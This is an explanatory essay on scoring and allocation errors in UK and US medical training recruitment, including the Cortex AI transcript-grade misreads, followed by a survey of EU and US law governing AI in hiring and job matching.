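In early 2007, junior doctors began applying for specialist training through a new website, the Medical Training Application Service (MTAS), as part of a wider reform of medical training called Modernising Medical Careers. According to PharmaTimes' *Train in vain?*, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, had asked for a delay in June 2006. NHS England's *Lessons learned from implementing Modernising Medical Careers* reports that the reformers largely ignored early warnings and feedback from pilots.

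Doctors applying for training posts complained of badly worded forms and security lapses, according to *Tooke Report on Modernising Medical Careers calls for independent body* (Berry, 2008). The forms relied on short written answers, which critics called creative writing exercises. In April 2007, Channel 4 News found that outsiders could read applicants' personal details online, including phone numbers and sexual orientation. Thousands of doctors ended the year without a training post, although better software could not have created more posts.

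The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, dropped MTAS that May, but BMJ's *MTAS ‘scrapped’* (2007) reported that the first-round interviews it had arranged would still count. An inquiry led by Sir John Tooke called the system "rushed and poorly communicated", and the government handed most recruitment back to regional training bodies (Digital Health's *MTAS ‘rushed and poorly communicated’* (2007)). In May 2008 a parliamentary committee called the Department of Health's management "inept" and criticised the leaders of both the department and the medical profession for failing to take responsibility (Digital Health's *Health select committee brands DH ‘inept’* (2008)). A letter in the health-management magazine HSJ complained that nobody had been held to account and that the doctors who lost out had gained only recommendations from the inquiries.

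Tooke nevertheless thought a national electronic system was a good idea, provided it was secure and applicants couldn't cheat (Digital Health's *National IT system needed for medical recruitment* (2008)). National recruitment returned, and by 2018 it ran through a website called Oriel.

### Hundreds of offers recalled

In April 2018 the Royal College of Physicians sent out offers in 24 specialties to doctors entering their third year of specialist training. On May 3 it learned that some candidates' scores were wrong, so the recruitment system, Oriel, had ranked them wrongly and might have offered them the wrong jobs. In its *Apology for an error affecting ST3 medical specialty recruitment* (2018), the college blamed human error. The hospital doctors' union HCSA (2018) said the cause appeared to be copying and pasting between several Excel spreadsheets.

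Applicants seem to have found the mistake. According to Medibuddy's *ST3 job offers* (2018), a blog post from a firm that sells courses to doctors, a few of them compared their individual mark sheets with their scores on Oriel and saw that the two didn't match.

The college withdrew every offer and ran the process again because it couldn't correct one offer without changing others. If a wrongly ranked doctor had taken the last cardiology post in Leeds, the doctor who should have had it might have accepted a post in Hull that should have gone to someone else. The college first promised candidates time to revise their preferences, but then decided to use the preferences they had on May 4, which allowed new offers to begin on May 10, as the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh (2018) told its members.

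By the end of the month, the doctors who had lost offers had new posts, and 39 people who had initially received nothing also had offers, according to National Health Executive's *Junior doctor job offers reissued following admin error* (2018). But some of the doctors who had lost offers had already arranged moves and put deposits on homes, so a post in another city could still cost them money. HCSA wanted compensation for its members and would have preferred the college to honour the original offers where possible. Honouring them would have protected doctors who had done nothing wrong, but the NHS would have needed extra posts for those it had wrongly passed over. Health Education England, the body then responsible for NHS training, promised to examine difficult individual cases and commissioned an external review. There seems to be no public record of what the review found or whether anyone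 received compensation.

A similar mistake followed three years later, in October 2021, when a team of four was handling about 400 applications for higher training in anaesthetics. Interviewers entered their scores in one system, and the team copied them into regional spreadsheets, then a master spreadsheet, then Oriel. For the 24 candidates interviewed in Wales, somebody copied the column of ranks instead of the column of scores. The best candidate therefore got a score of 1 and the worst got 24. Even 24 was far too low to pass, so Oriel labelled all 24 candidates "unappointable".

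One applicant wrote in on the morning of October 25 to question the result, and the organisers closed Oriel to these applicants at 12:45. By late afternoon they had corrected the scores of 24 candidates. The correction changed the results of 35 people: ten gained an offer, ten lost one, three moved to a job they preferred and twelve moved to one they liked less.

Before seven the next morning, a candidate for a more junior grade questioned a test score. The team then found that eight people in that round had scores for a test they hadn't recently taken. A staff member had estimated the missing scores by looking at candidates with similar interview results.

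Health Education England's *HEE Anaesthetics Recruitment Significant Incident Final Report* (2021) blamed the system of work rather than individuals. Staff checked 10% of scores in every region, as the guidelines required, but nobody could confirm having checked the total interview scores, and nobody noticed that Wales had no successful candidates. The reviewers recommended linking the two systems directly, standardising the spreadsheets and considering a check of all the data. According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Statement regarding past system failures at the Anaesthetic National Recruitment Office* (2023), anaesthetists obtained the review only through a freedom of information request. By then the organisers had also apologised for inviting the wrong candidates to interview (School of Anaesthesia's *Hiding errors efficiently*).

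### The Foundation Programme replaces marks with a draw

New doctors in the UK spend two years in the Foundation Programme, which sends them to regional groups of hospitals called foundation schools. In 2013 the organisers began ranking applicants partly on a situational judgement test, a multiple-choice paper about how to behave at work. A scanner read the answer sheets. The applicants with the highest combined scores got their preferred schools first.

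On February 19, staff discovered that the scanner had misread one Imperial College London student's paper. The organisers ran further checks, the supplier said a second scan had given identical results, and the match went ahead the next day. Pulse's *Foundation programme error was ‘second in a week’* reported that the organisers had assured the BMA the first error was an isolated incident. After the results came out on February 25, Imperial checked the answers of nine students and found ten more errors.

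According to McLachlan and Illing in *SJT Review*, the scanner had flagged so many sheets for checking by hand that its lone operator couldn't keep up. The scanning company responded by making the machine more sensitive, and it began reading faint marks, including answers that students had rubbed out. The company was a subcontractor and didn't fully understand that the organisers would use its data to rank people. The organisers had tested the questions extensively, but nobody had written a plan for errors in handling the results.

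Staff from medical schools then checked the data against the answer sheets by hand. They found errors affecting 353 of the 8,162 applicants, or 4.3%. The rerun changed 148 allocations, 77 for the worse and 71 for the better (MDDUS's *Error sparks trainee jobs re-shuffle* (2013)). Most of the wrong marks probably didn't affect anybody's job. But a wrong mark in a ranking can harm people whose own marks are right, whereas in an ordinary exam it usually matters only to the student concerned, and only near a grade boundary.

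The company had quoted an accuracy of 99.99%. If that meant one error in 10,000 answers, there would still be about 208 errors across 8,000 students with 260 answers each, and each error could affect a different student.

The organisers later abandoned the test for other reasons. *Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) argued that neither the test nor the measure of academic record was fit for purpose. Ranking students encouraged them to compete when the NHS wanted them to work as a team, and students from ethnic minorities had consistently scored lower on the test. Since 2024, a computer has ranked applicants at random. The BMA and the Medical Schools Council supported the change.

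The new method also fills places in a different order. As Pulse describes it, the system gives as many people as possible their first choice, then offers everyone else the highest school on their list that still has a place. Suppose London, Leeds and Belfast have one place each. Kit and Lena both want London first and Leeds second, while Omar wants Leeds first. The draw ranks Kit first, Lena second and Omar third. Kit gets London and Omar gets Leeds. Lena has to go to Belfast, although she drew a better number than Omar and would have got Leeds under the old method.

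Lena could have got Leeds by listing it first, so this method has the same weakness as the Boston mechanism, and a high share of applicants getting their first choice can be just as misleading. She also has to submit her list before the draw, so she can't know whether London is a reasonable risk.

Students have mostly objected to the loss of control. In a letter to the BMJ, *New allocation system for foundation training leaves doctors demoralised* (2024), a member of the first randomly ranked cohort described the powerlessness of new doctors sent far from their families and friends. Some students had to fill the unpopular posts under the old system too, but students could improve their chances by working harder. The objection to drawing lots is stronger for specialised posts that include research, where aptitude matters more. Kinesis Magazine's *Changes to process undermine the Specialised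 Foundation Programme* reports calls to fill those posts based on aptitude instead.

The UK Foundation Programme will still rank applicants randomly for 2027, and applicants must rank every foundation school, according to its *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme*. But a priority group, mainly graduates of British medical schools, now gets places before anyone else. In the organisers' example, 1,000 priority applicants and 500 others compete for 1,200 places. All 1,000 priority applicants get a place, and the random ranking decides which 200 of the others do. The remaining 300 go on a reserve list.

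Applicants can no longer lose a place because of a misread answer sheet, but they have also lost a way to catch mistakes. The doctors in 2018 could check their scores against a mark sheet, whereas a random number has no correct value to check it against. The organisers could make the draw checkable by publishing the program that generates the ranks and agreeing to start it from a number outside their control, such as the result of a later public lottery.

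### Cortex misreads some grades

Applicants' grades are hard for American residency programmes to compare. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and the share of students who get honours in a core clerkship, or hospital placement, ranges from 5% at some schools to 99.9% at others. Cortex, made by the software company Thalamus, extracts grades from transcripts and shows how each compares with other students' grades. From July 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) gave every programme using its application service free access to Cortex, saying that the tool halved screening time on average.

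At the start of that autumn's recruitment season, users noticed that some grades in Cortex didn't match the transcripts. Thalamus acknowledged "a small number of reports" on October 6. Ten days later, it said in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) that it had received ten reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. The company said that accuracy was above 99.3% after corrections and that only about 10% of programmes had so far used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. It blamed poor or misaligned scans and denied that the AI had made up grades.

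Thalamus also pointed out that the original transcripts were always available, and that programmes couldn't sort or reject applicants by the extracted grades. In every reported case, it said, the reviewer had found the correct grade in the original documents. But a reviewer who believed a wrong grade would not have reported it, so the ten reports are weak evidence of how many errors went unnoticed.

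At 99.3% accuracy, up to seven in every thousand grades are wrong. If an applicant has seven clerkship grades and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993⁷, or about 4.8%. Among 50,000 applicants, that would be roughly 2,400 people. But errors caused by bad scans probably cluster. If each bad scan spoiled all seven of an applicant's grades, the same error rate would affect about 350 people, but much more severely. These figures are upper limits for the corrected system. Thalamus didn't publish an error rate for the days before the corrections.

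How much harm these mistakes did depends on whether reviewers read the transcripts. Thalamus relied on them to do so, but its *Cortex Application Screening* offered to save busy reviewers that work, advertising accuracy above 95% "so faculty can focus on reviewing key data" instead of searching through transcripts.

Applicants couldn't check for themselves. Thalamus' first statement, *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), advised them not to contact programmes about their transcripts. Thalamus didn't email applicants individually, because it wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic". It later apologised to those who would have liked to know more.

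Elite Medical Prep's *AI Is Already Screening Your Residency Application*, by a tutor who had just been through the match, gives a less reassuring account. It cites a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, in which Bachina and colleagues warned that such tools lacked independent evaluation and read international transcripts less accurately. The same error might affect an application at several programmes without the applicant ever learning of it. The criticism is fair, although the tutoring firm sells advice to anxious applicants. Nobody independent seems to have measured how often Cortex was wrong, or whether anyone lost an interview because of it.

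Thalamus promised a portal where applicants and medical schools could check and confirm the extracted grades, in time for the season that began in July 2026. The company announced changes to its applicant software that month, but there seems to be no public record of whether the portal opened. The AAMC confirmed in 2026 that Cortex was still extracting grades from transcripts.

Without the software, applications might still not be read carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* cites an analysis of more than 6,400 residency applications, nearly half of which may not have received a full review, partly because reviewers had too many to read. AI might find good applicants whom a tired reader missed. A fair trial would compare how often Cortex and human reviewers made mistakes with the same applications.

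### Why the errors reached applicants

A parallel run could have caught several of these failures. The organisers would put the same applications through the old and new systems and investigate any differences in the results before either set counted. The American doctors' match did something similar in its rehearsal year, when students found the flaw in the trial rule before any jobs depended on it. Cortex had been in use since 2020, but the free offer brought in many programmes that skipped the usual training. Some users then mistook correct percentiles for errors.

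AI makes it easier to launch a system everywhere at once, but it also makes it easy to read documents a second time. A second reading helps only if it can catch the first one's errors. In 2013 a repeat scan gave false reassurance. Thalamus ran the affected transcripts through three ChatGPT models, which could easily share mistakes because language models tend to get the same things wrong. It also compared the grades in each transcript with those it extracted from the school's separate written evaluation of the student, which is a better check because a smudge on one document won't appear on the other.

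Some checks don't need AI. If half of all candidates normally passed the anaesthetics interview, and their results were independent, the chance that all 24 in Wales would fail was about one in 17 million. A simple program could have stopped the upload and flagged it for someone to check.

Relying on a single supplier spreads mistakes the way a shared screening model does, because one misread grade can affect an applicant at every programme. The supplier can at least correct an error everywhere at once, as the anaesthetics team did in an afternoon, but only after it learns of the error.

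In 2013, 2018 and 2021, people outside the organising teams spotted errors that the official checks had missed. They could do so because they had seen their marks or could ask for the underlying answers. AI screening often removes this safeguard, since applicants seldom see what the system has extracted or inferred. A portal that showed them this information would help with grades, which can be checked against the transcript. It would help less with the badges for "academic career interest" that, according to Elite Medical Prep, some tools award based on a personal statement, because an applicant who disagrees with such a badge can't prove it wrong.

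An applicant who finds a mistake before the match can have it corrected without taking a job from anyone. Once offers have gone out, the organisers must withdraw some, create extra posts or leave the mistake in place. A clearinghouse could publish each person's data, allow a week for corrections and only then run the algorithm. This would be harder in ordinary hiring, where vacancies close on different days and an employer may fill the job before a rejected applicant learns of the mistake. A right to appeal helps her much less by then. AI could speed up appeals by comparing a disputed entry with the original document, as long as a person, rather than the system that made the mistake, decides the difficult cases.

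Organisations can avoid responsibility most easily when several of them each handle part of the work. The 2013 answer sheets passed from the Medical Schools Council to a printer and then to the scanning company. With Cortex, a medical school supplies the transcript, Thalamus extracts the grades, the AAMC provides the tool and the residency programme makes the decision. Each can reasonably blame another. AI makes this harder because staff can trace a wrong column in a spreadsheet within hours, but may never discover why a model misjudged a personal statement. A record of what the software read, what it produced and who changed it would at least show where an error entered. The Royal College of Physicians handled this part of the 2018 failure well by accepting full responsibility at once and writing to every candidate, including those whose offers would not change.

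## What does the law require of AI that matches people to jobs?

The European Union's AI Act treats software that helps choose whom to hire as high-risk. From December 2, 2027, vendors must build automatic logging into this software, and employers must keep the logs for at least six months. Most of the Act's other duties for hiring software start on the same day.

The original date was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on how vendors manage quality. The EU already bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets the ban as covering job interviews too.

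Vendors will have to assess risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can overrule it. They will also have to certify their own compliance and register the product in an EU database. Employers must follow the vendor's instructions, have a trained person oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is used in decisions about them. Rejected applicants can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. Public employment services must also assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system. The rules apply to American and British companies that assess candidates in the EU, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out. Products already on sale when the rules start are mostly exempt until the vendor changes their design significantly.

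### Which matching systems count as high-risk?

On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. It isn't binding, and there seems to be no final version yet. The Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, classifies software that ranks candidates for a recruiter as high-risk even if the recruiter can ignore the ranking. Human involvement isn't enough to exempt a system, according to *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm. The high-risk examples also include an employment agency's tool that suggests vacancies to job-seekers and a platform's ranking of self-employed workers for its customers.

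The high-risk rules do not cover tools that candidates run for themselves. Examples include a tool that tailors a CV to a vacancy and one that ranks vacancies, provided that only the candidate sees the results. Most personal agents would therefore be exempt. Ana's agent would be harder to classify if its maker earned a fee for every worker it sent to the depot, because the exemption assumes that employers have no control over the tool.

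A job board's recommender resembles two of the examples. Like the candidate's own tool, it ranks vacancies for the person looking at them. It also affects who learns about a vacancy, which is why the Commission treats targeted job advertising as high-risk. If the recommender never shows Ana the library's advertisement, she loses the chance to learn about the job from it, whichever comparison a regulator prefers. The advertising example seems the better fit, since the platform decides what she sees.

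A conventional central match is probably outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, and deferred acceptance is such a rule. A match that used a model to score the applicants would probably be covered. One high-risk example is an AI system that assigns teachers or doctors to public posts using test scores, preferences, seniority and the available vacancies, which describes a clearinghouse fairly well.

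The exemptions could also cover tools that make some of the mistakes that have hurt applicants before. Software performs a narrow procedural task if it only extracts information from CVs and files it for recruiters to search. A tool that only copied grades from transcripts might qualify for the same reason, even though a misread grade can lose an applicant an interview. The case for an exemption would be weaker if the tool also compared those grades with other students', as Cortex does. Vendors that rely on an exemption must still register the system and write down their reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

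### Automated decisions and platform work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives European applicants some protection. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people, and it gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. An employer can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a specific law allows it or if the applicant explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision and can contest it.

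It can be hard to tell whether an automated system made a decision "alone". Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a screening model shows the recruiter 50 of them, and the recruiter chooses one. A person made the hire, but nobody looked at the other 950 applicants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a screening score, which would make the vendor responsible as well as the employer. But each of the 950 would be complaining about her own rejection, and the rule gives nobody a reason to ask whether the same model had rejected her at ten other firms.

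The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who already work through a platform. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery, but not sites that only advertise jobs. Platforms must tell workers which factors drive the automated decisions and how much each one counts. If the system suspends an account, refuses payment or makes a similarly serious decision, the worker is entitled to an explanation and a human review.

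The platform must also evaluate, at least every two years, how its automated decisions affect the people who work through it, and must involve their representatives in the evaluation. The evaluation covers the whole workforce, so it could reveal that a dispatch system was giving the same drivers the worst jobs every week. Workers can also take their ratings and reviews to another platform, which makes it easier to leave. People looking for permanent jobs on an ordinary job board have none of these protections.

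### Can applicants sue the vendor?

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers. Workday replied that it supplies software and doesn't hire anybody for its customers.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports. She reasoned that employers delegate no responsibility to a spreadsheet or an email program, but that Workday's tools allegedly did the employer's traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. According to the extract in the National Law Review, she distinguished this from applying an employer's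 criteria "in a rote way". Federal law defines an employment agency as a business that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. A job platform with a recommender comes closer to that definition than Workday did, so it might face both kinds of claim.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective action against Workday. They all claimed that its recommendations disadvantaged older applicants, and she thought common evidence could settle whether this was true, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Her ruling treats one vendor's software as a single hiring policy used by hundreds of employers. Such private suits matter more now because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing civil-rights law against practices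 that have a discriminatory effect but no proven intent.

The plaintiffs have won most of the preliminary arguments since then. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination protects applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In June she let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a vendor is liable for its own conduct under that law, so plaintiffs don't first have to prove a case against its customers. Because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California, applicants in other states may also be able to use the law.

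No court has found that the software discriminated. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that hadn't switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

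That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most applications fail everywhere, so a list of rejections from people who chose to sue could look much the same at both groups of employers even if the software lowered their chances. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through with and without the software. But the data that Workday handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. Applicants also usually can't find out whether a model scored them, so they may be unable to prove a good claim.

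### City and state rules

New York City tries to produce such evidence in advance. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and warn candidates before using the tool. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each group and divides it by the highest group's rate.

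The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, so a tool could reject everyone over 40 without the audit showing it. Employers can also use an audit that pools several employers' data, which can hide bias in individual positions, as the overall ratio did in the pymetrics data.

Few employers seem to comply. Early in 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but it rarely looks for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported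 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

State rules mostly extend discrimination law to software. Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have covered automated hiring decisions and required employers to keep the related data for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules are due to require businesses to notify many Californians before using software in place of human judgement to hire them or assign them work, and in some cases to let them opt out. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, and it requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI. In October 2026, Connecticut stopped employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports.

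Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious of these laws. As passed, it required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems every year and offer rejected applicants an appeal, with human review where possible. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026 while they debated a rewrite, so the 2024 text shows what they wanted but is a less reliable guide to employers' current obligations.

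### Do these laws miss the market?

Almost all of these rules apply to a decision, an employer or a product, but a match can fail even when all three comply.

| Law | What it examines |
|---|---|
| GDPR rule on automated decisions | One decision about one person |
| AI Act | One vendor's system and each employer's use of it |
| Platform Work Directive | One platform's treatment of its workers |
| Discrimination law, as in the Workday case | One employer's or vendor's effect on protected groups |
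| New York City's audit law | One tool's selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| State rules on AI in hiring | Mostly one employer's or vendor's decisions |
| Digital Services Act | One online platform, including how it ranks |

The clearest gap in these laws is that they do not address congestion. A personal agent that applies for 200 jobs overnight breaks none of them, and neither would a thousand more agents doing the same. The Commission's own examples show how easy it is to overlook crowding. A delivery app that tells couriers where demand will be high is outside the high-risk rules as long as they are free to ignore the advice. That is reasonable for one courier, but if every courier gets the same advice and follows it, they will all be waiting at the same restaurants.

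Discrimination tests also miss most correlated rejection. In the earlier example, ten employers shared a model and the same 500 of 1,000 seasonal workers were rejected every year. Suppose half of the 1,000 are women and the model passes 250 women and 250 men. The New York ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 if a different 250 women and 250 men were rejected each year. The Workday case is a partial exception because it concerns one vendor's effect across many employers. But the people shut out would still need to share an age, race, sex or disability, so someone every model marks down for an unusual career has no claim.

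The law deals better with the purpose of a platform's ranking, at least in Europe. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest platforms to publish the main factors behind their recommendations. The nurse in the earlier example might then learn that fees affected her list, although she couldn't tell from a phrase such as "relevance and commercial factors" that the clinic would have suited her better. The AI Act helps little here because a vendor tests its system against a purpose the vendor chose, so a model could be very accurate at picking the vacancy that brings in the largest fee.

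The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their systems pose to society and pay for independent audits. LinkedIn has been in this group since 2023, but the job site Indeed is not in it. The July 2026 regulation put the Commission in charge of AI built into such platforms and made those risk assessments its starting point. This is probably the best existing legal way to examine a whole job platform. But the risks listed in the law are ones such as discrimination and harm to public debate, so a regulator worried about crowded vacancies would have to present crowding as one of those.

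Japan's labour ministry came closer to thinking about the market when it objected that services like Rikunabi's would discourage students from exploring other jobs.

### How public matches are governed

The American doctors' match has rules that cover several things these laws leave out, although no AI regulator oversees it. It publishes its algorithm, and its board includes a minority of medical students and residents. Applicants and hospitals sign an agreement that binds them to the result, and the organisers can bar those who break it from future matches. Hospitals may not ask applicants how they plan to rank them or where else they have applied, the kind of information that Rikunabi sold. The organisers also publish detailed results every year and have let researchers study the submitted lists. Roth and Peranson relied on those lists to show how few hospitals stood to gain by misreporting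 their preferences.

| Practice in the doctors' match | Nearest requirement for AI matching |
|---|---|
| A published matching rule | Main ranking factors, under the Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive |
| Applicants on the board | None; platforms and employers must sometimes inform or consult workers' representatives |
| Penalties for breaking a match | None; fines punish breaches of the law, not broken commitments |
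| Data for researchers | Access to data from very large platforms, under the Digital Services Act |

The AI Act doesn't require any of the four. Its documentation goes mainly to regulators and the employers that buy the software, and its public database describes products without showing who got which job. Workers' representatives can speak for a company's staff, but job applicants usually have no representatives. Researchers who want a large platform's data must show they are studying one of the risks in the Digital Services Act, so a study of unstable matches might not qualify.

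The operator of an AI matchmaker could adopt most of these practices by contract, as the doctors' match did, but would have less reason to. Hospitals and students could have stayed out of the match if they distrusted it, and when students objected to the algorithm, the board eventually replaced it. A job-seeker who suspects that LinkedIn favours employers who pay can read the main ranking factors and, in Europe, choose recommendations that aren't based on profiling her, but no law gives her a say in what the ranking should be designed to achieve.
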